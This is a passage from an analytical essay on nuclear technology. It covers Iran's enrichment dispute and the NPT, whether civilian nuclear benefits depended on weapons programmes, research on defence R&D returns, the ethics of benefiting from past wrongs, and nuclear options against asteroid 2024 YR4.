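Iran joined the NPT at the start, built enrichment plants with Khan's technology, hid some of them, and said all along that it wanted only civilian power. A 2015 agreement limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, far above what any power station uses. Making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes 193 units of enrichment work, and about 4 of those remain once the uranium has reached 60 percent.

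Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. By then Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent to make roughly ten bombs if enriched further. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, a new war began in February 2026, and in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. On 13 November the agency said it could not conclude that no material had been diverted. It also does not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

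At the board's meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The Iranian ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the interruption meant blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

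Najafi has a point about the incentives. Governments accept inspection partly as protection against suspicion, and Iran's inspected sites were bombed anyway. This had happened before, since many of the programmes covered in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under safeguards. But Iran had no convincing civilian reason for so much uranium at 60 percent, and its refusal now makes the suspicion worse. The bombing destroyed machines, but it also meant that inspectors no longer knew where the uranium was, which had been the most useful thing safeguards provided.

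Iranian MPs have been debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said in late November that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided, according to the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026).

The treaty's review conference failed in May over the same dispute. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran never acquiring nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded sites had been dropped. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference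 ends with a whimper*, argues that these conferences should not concentrate on regional issues, because they also caused the failures of 2015 and 2022. That would make agreement easier, but Iran is more than a regional issue because it raises the main question about Article IV, which is how far a member may go towards a bomb while calling the work peaceful.

The ban on explosions looks weaker as well. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons. His energy secretary soon explained that this meant testing components without a nuclear explosion, but President Putin asked his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests. If either country exploded a weapon, it would be hard to persuade others that the test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, still forbids peaceful explosions. NPT members without nuclear weapons would still be bound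 by their promise not to make nuclear explosive devices of any kind.

### Which branches can be separated

A good test of this separation is how much work a government would still have to do to get a bomb after deciding to cheat, because that work determines how long other governments have to respond.

| Branch | What the government would still need | What can keep it apart from weapons |
|---|---|---|
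| Hospital and farm isotopes | Almost everything | Ordinary licensing |
| Power reactor on imported fuel | A reprocessing plant and a bomb design | Inspections, and a supplier that takes back spent fuel |
| Reprocessing | A bomb design, and perhaps weeks of work | Doing without it |
| Enrichment | A bomb design, and weeks or months of further enrichment | A few jointly owned plants under constant inspection |
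| Submarine reactor with weapons-grade fuel | A bomb design and a way to extract the uranium | Low-enriched fuel, and checks before and after use |
| Peaceful explosive | Little or nothing | A complete ban |

Iran's power station at Bushehr is a good example of the second row. Russia supplies the fuel and has agreed to take it back after use. The strikes did not damage Bushehr, and it was the only site in Iran that inspectors visited in the quarter before the November meeting. Western governments have worried about Iran's centrifuges for over twenty years and much less about this reactor.

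Reprocessing is easy to give up, since fresh uranium has usually been cheaper than recycled plutonium. Enrichment is harder to give up because most reactors need enriched uranium. The IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019, so that a country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons does not need its own enrichment plant. The reserve holds only about enough to fill one large reactor, so it offers limited security to a country that plans to run ten.

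Countries without enrichment plants also ask why they should renounce a technology that Britain, France and the United States keep. Lilienthal's committee addressed this in 1946 by proposing that no country, including the United States, should have a national plant. No later proposal has gone as far, and the countries that already enrich uranium would have to give up the most under such a plan.

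## Whether the civilian benefits needed the weapons programmes

The overlap between civilian and military nuclear work also gives defenders of the weapons an argument. Reactors generate about a tenth of the world's electricity, and doctors use reactor-made isotopes in tens of millions of scans a year. If these benefits came out of the bomb project, perhaps they should count in its favour. David Hambling's popular book *Weapons Grade* (2005) makes a similar case for military research in general, with nuclear power as one example. Few people think spin-offs alone justify a weapon. Defenders usually add them to a case that rests on winning or deterring a war.

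*The might of military research*, a Physics World review of Hambling's book, calls it oversimplistic to find an old source of funding and conclude that society would lack the benefits if the money had gone elsewhere. The reviewer is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it could still be true. That depends on what would have happened without the weapons programmes.

### Counting only the difference

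The counterfactual benefit of a programme is the benefit with it minus the benefit without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapons programme leads to a civilian technology worth $2 billion a year, starting in 1957. By the end of 2026 the technology has been worth $140 billion. Suppose also that without the weapons programme, civilian researchers would have had it ready in 1972. The programme's counterfactual benefit is then $30 billion, for the 15 years from 1957 to 1971, and the other $110 billion would have come anyway.

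The weapons programmes get more credit if the civilian technology might never have been developed without them. If the chance of that was one in ten, the expected credit rises from $30 billion to $41 billion (0.9 × $30 billion + 0.1 × $140 billion).

The benefit of the weapons programme also depends on what the government would otherwise have done with the money. If it could have spent the same sum on civilian research and had the technology by 1962, choosing weapons brought the technology only five years earlier, a gain worth $10 billion. The right comparison for finding out what the bomb project caused is what would probably have happened without it, while judging whether it was a good way to get reactors requires comparing it with a reactor programme.

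Even a large benefit would not answer some objections, such as Forge's point that weapon designers cannot know who will use their plans. But the test can show whether there is much benefit to weigh against those objections.

### Fission before the bomb

The discovery of fission did not need a weapons programme. The chemists who split uranium in Berlin in 1938 were doing ordinary research at a civilian institute. In Paris the following spring, Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski showed that fission releases extra neutrons. In May 1939, with their colleague Francis Perrin, they filed patents on producing energy from a chain reaction and on keeping it stable. A Belgian mining company supplied several tons of uranium oxide for their experiments.

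The same group filed a third patent that week, for an explosive. Anyone who understood the reactor could see that a bomb might be possible, so civilian fission research was never likely to proceed without thought of weapons. That doesn't mean the reactor needed the bomb. In 1941 a British government committee reported on both and judged the reactor promising for peacetime but of little use in the war. The war probably delayed reactor work in Europe, since the Germans occupied Paris in 1940 and Halban and Kowarski fled to England with most of the world's heavy water.

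American fission research also began in universities. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) reports that before the war, foundations and industry paid for most American academic research, and that many academics were wary of government money. The government funded early uranium work at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley before the Army took over the project.

How much credit the military gets can depend on how far back one looks. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) describes a dispute over this in the 1960s. A Defense Department study called HINDSIGHT traced the research behind twenty weapons systems over about twenty years and found that most of it had a military motive. Studies for the National Science Foundation went further back and found that earlier science with no military purpose had mattered much more. Similarly, the nuclear reactor looks like a military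 invention if its history starts in 1942, but like a civilian discovery that the military took over if it starts in 1938.

### Isotopes for medicine

Nuclear medicine also began before the bomb, with the cyclotron, a machine that drives charged particles round in a spiral and fires them at a target. At Berkeley in 1938, John Livingood and Glenn Seaborg used one to make iodine-131. The thyroid gland absorbs iodine, so a radioactive form can show how the gland is working or destroy part of it. In 1941 Saul Hertz, a doctor in Boston, began using radioiodine from a cyclotron at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to treat patients with overactive thyroids.

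Cyclotrons made only small amounts of radioisotopes. A reactor can irradiate many samples at once, and the wartime reactor at Oak Ridge was free for this work after the war. In August 1946 Oak Ridge sent its first civilian shipment, a little carbon-14, to a cancer hospital in St. Louis. More than a thousand shipments followed within a year. Patients in the late 1940s benefited from the Manhattan Project because it had left a working reactor behind.

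Without the weapons programmes, the wait for these benefits would have depended on when someone built a research reactor for science or medicine, a much smaller job than building a power station. Private donors could already pay for big machines. In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation promised more than a million dollars for a giant cyclotron at Berkeley. A civilian research reactor by the early 1950s seems quite possible, though this is a guess.

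Hospitals also had alternatives to reactors. Cyclotrons make the fluorine-18 used in many cancer scans today. Reactors supply the raw material for technetium-99m, the most widely used medical isotope, but Canadian researchers have shown that cyclotrons can make it too. For radiotherapy, hospitals in rich countries have largely replaced cobalt-60 from reactors with linear accelerators, which speed up electrons with microwaves. Those machines drew heavily on wartime radar, so medicine would still have benefited from military research without the bomb.

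### Ruttan's case for nuclear power

Of the civilian benefits, nuclear power is the least likely to have been developed without the weapons programmes. The economist Vernon Ruttan examined six technologies that had spread through the American economy, including aircraft, computers and the internet. He thought nuclear power was the clearest example of one that would not have been developed without military spending.

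Ruttan is more cautious in the abstract of a paper with the same title, where he says that the development of all these industries would have been "substantially delayed". In the invented example above, "never" is worth $140 billion, while a 15-year delay is worth $30 billion.

His reasons support the weaker claim better. In a lecture based on the book, Ruttan argues that private firms have little incentive to develop a radically new technology, because development takes decades and other firms capture much of the gain. Few companies can wait even ten years for a return. Electricity companies did hardly any nuclear research and assumed that a reactor was "just another way to boil water". The first American plants support his argument, since no company would have chosen to pay for one as expensive as Shippingport.

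That is a good argument against expecting private companies to develop nuclear power alone, but a government can also pay for civilian research. Ruttan himself notes that for more than thirty years from the late 1930s, foundations, civilian agencies and national laboratories paid for nearly all the research that led to biotechnology. When the American and Soviet armed forces became interested in biological weapons, they had to get the expertise from civilian laboratories.

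Governments also had civilian reasons to want reactors. Britain and France were short of fuel after the war. The oil shocks of the 1970s led the United States to greatly increase federal energy research, and if it had never built a reactor, it might well have started then. In that case, nuclear power would have come to America perhaps twenty years later than it did.

The economist Jurgen Brauer rejects Ruttan's stronger claim. In *Review article* (2007), he argues that Ruttan follows each technology as it developed and seldom asks how else it might have developed. He also thinks that military money can divert research into designs that suit the armed forces, which resembles Cowan's argument about light-water reactors. If Cowan is right, the weapons programmes may have brought nuclear power sooner but also made it worse. Brauer can be too confident as well. He finds it "inconceivable" that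 mass production would not have come without the Army's gun orders, but his strong feeling that it was bound to happen is no better as evidence than Ruttan's feeling that it wasn't.

No country's experience clearly shows whether the civilian benefits needed the weapons programmes, because every postwar civilian programme could draw on wartime results. Canada developed a successful heavy-water power reactor without ever building a bomb of its own, but its programme grew out of a wartime laboratory in Montreal that was part of the Allied bomb effort. Halban and Kowarski both worked there.

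### What the early years were worth

If the war made nuclear power arrive sooner, the gain could still be large. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by generating electricity that would otherwise have come from fossil fuels. They estimated that it prevented about 76,000 deaths a year in the 2000s, with a range of 19,000 to 300,000.

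If the whole history of nuclear power had happened 15 years later, by 2009 it would have prevented only the deaths that it had actually prevented by 1994. The loss would be the deaths prevented in the last 15 years of the real record, roughly 70,000 a year, or about a million lives. This is several times the number of people who died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. So a defender of the Manhattan Project who relies on its civilian spin-offs has a serious point, even if nuclear power would have arrived 15 years later without the project.

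But the project also led to the arsenals. A million lives saved between 1945 and 2009 comes to about 16,000 a year. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, as assumed earlier, an increase of about 1 in 60,000 in the yearly chance of such a war would cancel that gain. Defenders think deterrence has saved far more lives than the spin-offs did, and critics think the weapons put far more at risk. The spin-offs would therefore decide the matter only if those much larger numbers nearly balanced.

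The civilian benefits also came mostly from a small part of the spending. *Atomic Audit*, the Brookings study, put American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. The Manhattan Project took about $20 billion of that, less than half of one percent. Most of the benefits came from that project and the navy's reactors, and the tens of thousands of warheads built afterwards added very little of civilian use. The spin-offs are therefore a better argument for having started the programme than for keeping the weapons.

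### What economists have measured

Economists have tried to measure the benefits of military research more generally. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) identified 257 large changes in the research budgets of the five main American agencies from 1947 to 2019. They read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn why each change happened. They excluded 46 that responded to short-term economic conditions, because a recession can affect both research budgets and productivity. Then they followed the economy for up to 15 years after the remaining changes.

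When a change in non-defence research raised the government's total stock of research by 1 percent, business productivity (the output firms get from a given amount of labour and capital) was eventually about 0.2 percent higher. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return on non-defence research at 140 to 210 percent, which means an extra dollar in the stock of research raises output by roughly $1.40 to $2.10 a year. Part of that gain comes through other firms using the results.

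Defence research gave no clear result. Productivity rose for some years after an increase in spending and then fell back. In one model, the estimated effect of non-defence research is 0.10, while the range for defence research runs from −0.22 to 0.39. That range includes a harmful effect, no effect, and an effect almost four times as large as the non-defence estimate. The evidence therefore doesn't show that defence research is useless to civilians.

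Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy slows the spread of military results. Defence and non-defence research funding also pay for different work. Up to 32 cents of each extra non-defence dollar went to basic research, while up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, which turns existing knowledge into products. Spin-offs from defence research might also take longer than 15 years to appear.

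A more recent study, *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026), found that American defence research brought some benefit abroad. It followed productivity in 69 other economies from 1980 to 2019. Productivity rose by up to 0.4 percent after an increase in American defence research and by up to 0.6 percent after a similar increase in non-defence research, and the gain from non-defence research lasted much longer.

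Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, asked whether public money for research replaces private money or attracts more of it. They used data on 26 industries in the rich countries of the OECD, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. They needed changes in funding that were unrelated to an industry's prospects, because a government might fund industries that were about to grow anyway. They used changes in each country's total defence research, which follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and assumed that each industry received a fixed share, so a rise in the total gave aerospace a lot more money and textiles very little.

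"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that 10 percent more government-funded research led to 5 or 6 percent more privately funded research. It estimates that American firms spend $85 billion a year more on research than they would without the government's defence research. The effect on productivity was positive but small. American defence research grew by a third after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and this increase raised yearly productivity growth by about 0.005 percentage points.

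Gross and Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, an agency that signed more than 2,200 research contracts during the Second World War, worth over $9 billion in today's money. They compared places and technologies that received a lot of this work with others that received none but had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those with no funding. The gap kept growing after the agency closed, mainly because new firms and inventors gathered in the funded clusters. In the county around Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the main radar laboratory was, inventors patented ten times as much in electronics in 1960 as they had before the war.

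### Why the findings can all be true

The groups measured different things over different periods. Private research can rise with little effect on productivity if a defence contractor spends its own money on work that few other firms can use. Moretti and colleagues relate private research to government funding in the previous year. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find that private research rises after defence spending increases, but it falls below its earlier path in the longer run.

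Clancy suggests in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that Moretti and colleagues may be crediting defence research with some of the effects of civilian research. Countries that increase defence research tend to increase civilian research as well, with a correlation of 0.29, and Moretti and colleagues do not separate the two in their productivity estimates.

The wartime contracts were also unlike most defence research since. The OSRD paid for penicillin and malaria treatments as well as weapons, and many of its results had civilian uses after the war. It gave university scientists far more government money than they had ever had, at a time when there was very little federal research outside agriculture. The same sum added to a large existing defence budget would probably change much less.

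### One programme among many

None of these figures measures the return on the Manhattan Project. The project ended before Fieldhouse and Mertens's data begin, and Moretti and colleagues study much later decades. Most of it falls outside Gross and Sampat's study because the Army ran the project from 1942 and placed its own contracts.

Budget categories are another difficulty. Fieldhouse and Mertens count nuclear weapons and naval reactors as defence research, but civilian energy and physics as non-defence, even when the same government department pays for both. A civilian reactor project in the 1950s that relied on wartime physics would therefore add to the return on non-defence research. To credit the bomb programme, an economist would have to decide how much of the project's result was due to the earlier work, which the productivity data can't show.

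A poor average civilian return from military projects does not show that the Manhattan Project had a poor return, because most projects may produce little for civilians while one produces a great deal. But governments have to choose projects before they know which one that will be. People who list nuclear power as a spin-off seldom list the nuclear bomber, Project Pluto or the Orion spaceship, which cost money and gave civilians almost nothing. Brauer similarly complains that Ruttan's examples leave out failures, and mentions the American missile defence programme of the 1980s as one that had yielded no technology of wide use.

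Productivity figures leave out many of the things that matter most here, including the poisoned villages on the Techa, the risk of nuclear war, and the value to a patient of being cured.

### What governments would have done and what they could have done

Ruttan's defenders can accept that civilian research gives better returns and still say that the comparison is unrealistic. Congress would not have voted $2 billion for reactors and medical isotopes in 1942. Fear of Germany secured the money for the weapons programme, which also produced the isotopes.

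This is probably true, but a government can't easily use it as an excuse. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published a puzzle about this in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book. If he accepts, he could write the review on time, but he never will. Jackson and Pargetter said that he should decline, because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. Their critics say that he should accept, because he is able to write it and his laziness doesn't excuse him.

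On the first view, a weapons programme gets credit for reactors that the government would not otherwise have funded. On the second, it gets credit only for what it achieved beyond a civilian programme that the government could have chosen. Even Jackson and Pargetter agreed that the professor ought to accept *and* write the review, so their view does not excuse a government for refusing to fund civilian research.

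A large civilian programme was also possible. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States created NASA and spent heavily on reaching the Moon. Military rivalry was the main reason, but most of the money went on a civilian project. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that productivity rose by about as much after increases in NASA's budget alone as it did after increases in other non-defence research funding.

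The excuse works better for individual scientists than for governments. A physicist in 1943 could not make Congress pay for a civilian reactor, and might reasonably have thought that a wartime laboratory was the only place to build one. The physicist could count the reactor as a reason to take the job, but would still have to weigh it against the laboratory's military purpose.

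## How a military origin should count against a peaceful use

Many people think a military origin should not count at all against a civilian benefit. Suppose two clinics treat overactive thyroids with iodine-131. One buys it from a reactor whose design goes back to the wartime plutonium project, and the other from a cyclotron with no military past. Both doses have the same effect on the patient. Refusing the reactor's iodine would leave somebody ill without helping anyone the weapons programme harmed.

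The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its source instead of by the evidence for it. People who think origins are irrelevant apply the same idea to tools. They judge a use by its current effects, because nobody can change how the tool came about.

Judging a peaceful use by its present effects is a good rule, but it excludes less than it seems to, because a military past can still have effects today. It may have shaped the design of something people use every day. A peaceful use may also help keep weapons laboratories open or make the weapons look respectable. The rule conflicts only with the idea that it can be wrong to gain from a past injustice even when the gain harms nobody today.

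### Traces in the design

Most power reactors descend from submarine engines, though the world probably lost little by settling on those designs. Peaceful nuclear explosives inherited more awkward features from their military origin. Livermore needed nine tests to turn a weapon into an explosive clean enough to propose for digging a canal.

In a recent example, engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, studied whether radar could set off a nuclear explosive at the right moment as it flew towards an asteroid. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sandia's simulation originally assumed flat ground, which makes sense for a warhead falling towards the Earth. The engineers rewrote the simulation because the surface of a small asteroid curves away from the radar, so the original version would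 have overestimated the echo.

The program's military origin was a clue to where it might have a fault, but once the engineers had corrected the program, its origin was no reason to trust it less.

### Work for the weapons laboratories

Nuclear-armed states rely on civilian industry for some of their skilled workers and tritium. Peaceful nuclear explosions depend on the weapons industry much more directly, because each one uses up a device that a weapons laboratory must design and a weapons factory must build.

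Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, had a civilian reason to ask for more nuclear explosions. In his *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, he told President Nixon that the agency needed to complete a minimum programme of cratering experiments before anyone could judge whether nuclear explosives could dig a canal across Central America. The plan by Haverly and colleagues to crush rock for carbon removal would need far more explosives, about one a day if each yielded a megaton.

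In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the weapons programme was keeping some surplus bomb parts because the government was considering using them against asteroids. Scientists from the three American weapons laboratories, Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos, helped write the study by Barbee and colleagues.

The more a peaceful use supports the weapons industry, the more that support matters. A useful test is whether the industry would shrink if the peaceful use stopped. Hospital isotopes do not sustain any arsenal, but a programme that needed a nuclear explosive every day would keep a factory open even in a disarmed world. Whether that is bad depends on the case for nuclear weapons, since someone who accepts deterrence may want the factory to stay open.

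### Plowshare as public relations

The AEC hoped Project Plowshare would improve people's opinion of nuclear weapons. In 1958 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, said the programme should highlight peaceful uses and so create a climate of world opinion "more favorable to weapons development and tests". Many governments and scientists were then calling for a ban on testing because of fallout. Officials had already judged Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace partly by its effect on foreign opinion, and had worried that weapons tests would undermine that effect.

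The public could find it hard to tell the peaceful and military programmes apart. In September 1961 the Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in testing, and President Kennedy ordered American tests to resume underground. The next month *Physics Today* published *Plowshare* (Lombard, 1961), an article by a Livermore physicist on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions. The magazine introduced it as a discussion of forms the resumed testing might take, so readers could learn about the tests as a branch of engineering.

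Plowshare did badly as public relations. Its studies in Alaska and craters in Nevada drew attention to fallout, and by the 1970s the programme had made many Americans more hostile to nuclear explosions.

The hope was still objectionable, because a well-dug harbour is no evidence that a country needs more warheads or that testing them is safe. A dishonest reason for promoting a project doesn't make the project useless, though, and if Alaskans had badly needed the harbour, Strauss's motives would have been a poor reason to refuse it. But the people who lived there had no use for it. When the promoters of a peaceful use have to look for customers, it is reasonable to suspect that they have another purpose.

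### Gaining from a wrong

The British political theorist Daniel Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, argues that people can owe something to the victims of a wrong they had no part in, simply because they gained from it. Butt imagines an island where four people live by growing a root crop, and each needs 200 kilos a year. A works hard and grows 700 kilos, while B, C and D grow just enough. D secretly diverts an underground river to steal water from B and C, but makes a mistake that doubles B's harvest to 400 kilos and leaves C and D with nothing. D dies, and C will starve without help.

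A has the most to spare, but Butt thinks B should be the one to help, because B's extra 200 kilos came from the same act that ruined C.

Butt also discusses an example by the philosopher Robert Fullinwider, who rejects such duties. While you are on holiday, your neighbour's enemy changes the instructions left for some builders, who resurface your driveway instead of your neighbour's. Fullinwider thinks you owe nothing, since you never asked for the work. Butt replies that you may owe part of the price. If the job cost £500 but you would have paid only £200, you owe your neighbour at most £200. Paying more would leave you worse off than if the enemy had done nothing, making you another victim.

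The duty rests on the idea that a person who condemns a wrong but keeps the proceeds doesn't take the condemnation seriously. This seems a good reason in the driveway case, where the same event produces both the gain and the loss. It usually applies less clearly to nuclear technology. A military origin is not in itself an injustice, and someone who thinks the Manhattan Project was a justified response to Germany can consistently use its products with a clear conscience. The same person might well think it was unjust to pour waste into the Techa River, but a French household with nuclear electricity gained nothing from that. Even where the duty applies, it requires payment to the victims, which gives nobody a reason to close a power station.

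A military origin counts much more heavily against a peaceful use when the benefit is knowledge taken from the victims. Radiation limits for hospital staff and reactor workers rest largely on a long study of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In its early years, the American commission that ran the study examined survivors but did not treat them. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over the people of Rongelap, in the Marshall Islands, and government doctors began to study them. The islanders went home in 1957, though the island was still contaminated, and the scientists wrote in a report that their living there would provide valuable data on human beings.

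Anyone who has had a safer X-ray has gained a little from these people's injuries. On Butt's view, the beneficiaries owe the injured medical care and compensation, and the debt is still mostly unpaid. A tribunal that the American and Marshallese governments set up awarded the islanders more than $2 billion, but its fund began with only $150 million.

Doctors have argued about the harder question of whether to use such knowledge at all. At Dachau, Nazi doctors put prisoners in iced water to learn how to revive airmen who had fallen into the sea, and killed more than eighty of them. In 1988 Robert Pozos, a hypothermia researcher at the University of Minnesota, wanted to use the results because no decent researcher could cool people that far. Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said he would not publish them. That year the US Environmental Protection Agency also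 dropped Nazi data on phosgene, a poison gas, from one of its studies after some of its own scientists protested.

Supporters of using the Dachau hypothermia data argued that it might save lives and that wasting it would do nothing for the dead. Opponents thought that citing it would treat murder as ordinary science. In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger showed that the records were inconsistent and probably partly faked, and therefore of little scientific use. His finding left little practical reason to use the hypothermia data, but the moral question remains for any reliable data obtained in the same way.

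The best argument for refusing data from unethical research is that rejection by journals gives today's researchers a reason to behave ethically. Even someone who cares only about present effects can accept this argument, but it hardly applies to nuclear spin-offs. No government built a bomb to get medical isotopes, so boycotting the isotopes would not discourage another government from building one.

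Other philosophers have questioned how widely Butt's principle applies. Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing*, say its supporters have neglected cases where it is implausible to place a duty on the beneficiaries. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) argues that there is a strong duty to give up the benefits only when other factors are present. According to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, the political theorist Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has challenged a common argument for the principle. In *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, Butt accepts that supporters must explain where the principle applies.

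Butt discusses George Sher's argument that, after many generations, most of the difference between rich and poor comes from what people did after the original wrong, and little comes directly from the wrong itself. This gives some reason to think that modern electricity customers owe very little to the victims of the 1940s. The argument is weaker where the victims could not recover, as on islands that stayed contaminated.

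### Weighing good uses against bad ones

Someone who has worked out how a technology's military past still matters must weigh it against the good the technology does. *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013) collects essays on how to do this, mostly about biology. Three of them examine double effect, expected value and precaution.

The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a private person must never aim to kill but may use deadly force in self-defence, since the defender aims only to survive. In the modern version, as the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke sets it out, an act with a foreseen bad effect is permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the bad effect, the good effect does not come about through the bad one, and the good is important enough to make up for the harm. For example, a driver whose brakes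 have failed may swerve away from children on a crossing, even though the car will probably hit a pedestrian, but may not use a bystander as a shield to save the children.

Uniacke thinks that dual use is not a typical case. Unlike the swerving car, which does harm directly, a discovery does harm only if somebody else decides to misuse it, and the discoverer often can't tell how likely that is. She compares the discoverer to a bartender who knows that some customer will eventually drive home drunk. She thinks people who can foresee a misuse and supply the means for it are partly responsible, and must try to prevent it.

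This makes the doctrine less lenient towards people who mean well. Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, similarly argues that focusing on researchers' intentions misses most of the ways harm occurs, because knowledge passes between many people. The doctrine's weak point is its requirement that the good be important enough. It gives no method for judging this when nobody knows the chance of misuse, which is usually the whole difficulty in dual-use cases.

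An expected value calculation makes the probabilities explicit. The philosopher Thomas Douglas imagines a scientist who could learn how to make a flu virus spread through the air. There is a 50 percent chance that the work leads to a vaccine that saves 5,000 people, and a 5 percent chance that terrorists use it to kill 100,000. The expected gain is 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500 lives and the expected loss is 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000, so by this measure the scientist should not do the work.

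The conclusion reverses if the chance of an attack is below 2.5 percent. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a few percentage points, so the calculation may only make a guess look precise. Douglas also notes that the method treats a guaranteed outcome and a gamble with the same average outcome as equally good, and that it ignores whether a harm was intended. He suggests treating expected value as a starting point that other arguments can override.

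The philosopher Steve Clarke distinguishes several versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. A strong version, adopted at a European conference on the seas in 1994, says that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is sufficient to stop an activity.

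Clarke mainly objects that the strong version can forbid every option at once. Nuclear power might cause an accident, coal makes climate change worse, and doing without the electricity might cause unrest. People seldom notice the problem because they apply the rule only to the danger they have in mind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and by one estimate the extra traffic killed 350 people in three months, more than had died aboard the four hijacked planes. The weaker versions avoid this problem but give little help in weighing the options.

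### Nuclear explosives for asteroids

A nuclear explosive kept to stop an asteroid is a good case for comparing these methods, because its purpose could hardly be better and the device is much the same as a warhead. The usual plan is to detonate it a short distance above the asteroid's surface. Radiation turns a thin layer of rock to vapour, which shoots into space and makes the asteroid recoil. A small push years in advance would make it miss Earth, and a much larger one would break it into pieces.

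In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that any technology that can reliably turn an asteroid away from the Earth could also turn a harmless one towards it, a problem that became known as the deflection dilemma. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so a malicious government would have many to choose from. Sagan and Ostro thought the danger of misuse might well be greater than the danger of a natural impact, given how people had behaved in the twentieth century. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan compared the dilemma to that of Camarina, an ancient Sicilian city whose people drained a marsh to end a plague and so opened a path for the army that destroyed them.

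An asteroid steered toward Earth would be a strange weapon, because the attack would take years and astronomers everywhere could watch it coming. A state that wanted to destroy a city could do so in half an hour with a missile. The asteroid would appeal mainly to someone who did not mind killing almost everybody. Such an attack is unlikely, but the harm would be so great that the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

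Asteroid 2024 YR4 let scientists study the problem with a real object. A survey telescope found it on 27 December 2024, and its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 peaked at about 3 percent on 18 February 2025. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) describes the worldwide observing campaign during the alert, which reached level 3 on the Torino scale of impact hazards, which runs from 0 to 10. Within days of the peak, new measurements had ruled out a collision with the Earth but left a chance of about 4 percent that the asteroid would hit the Moon. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, calculated that a lunar impact would release 6.5 megatons of energy and might, in the worst cases, expose satellites to years' worth of meteoroids within days.

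An early study, *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), suggested that a spacecraft could knock the asteroid off course by ramming it, as NASA's DART did to the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022. Barbee and colleagues judged deflection impractical and looked at ways to blow the asteroid apart instead. It was only about 60 metres across, with gravity so weak that a push of more than about a third of a centimetre per second might break it up. The later the push, the stronger it would have to be to make the asteroid miss the Moon, and in the worst case it would pass that limit in early 2029.

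Either of two methods could have shattered the asteroid. A heavy spacecraft launched between 2030 and 2032 could have broken up an object up to about 81 metres wide, which is larger than almost any likely size for the asteroid. A 334-kiloton nuclear explosive would have been enough even at the asteroid's highest estimated mass, but only if it went off 12 metres from the surface. Barbee and colleagues therefore considered a one-megaton device, which could go off 85 metres away. At an approach speed of 20 kilometres a second, that still left about four milliseconds to detonate it.

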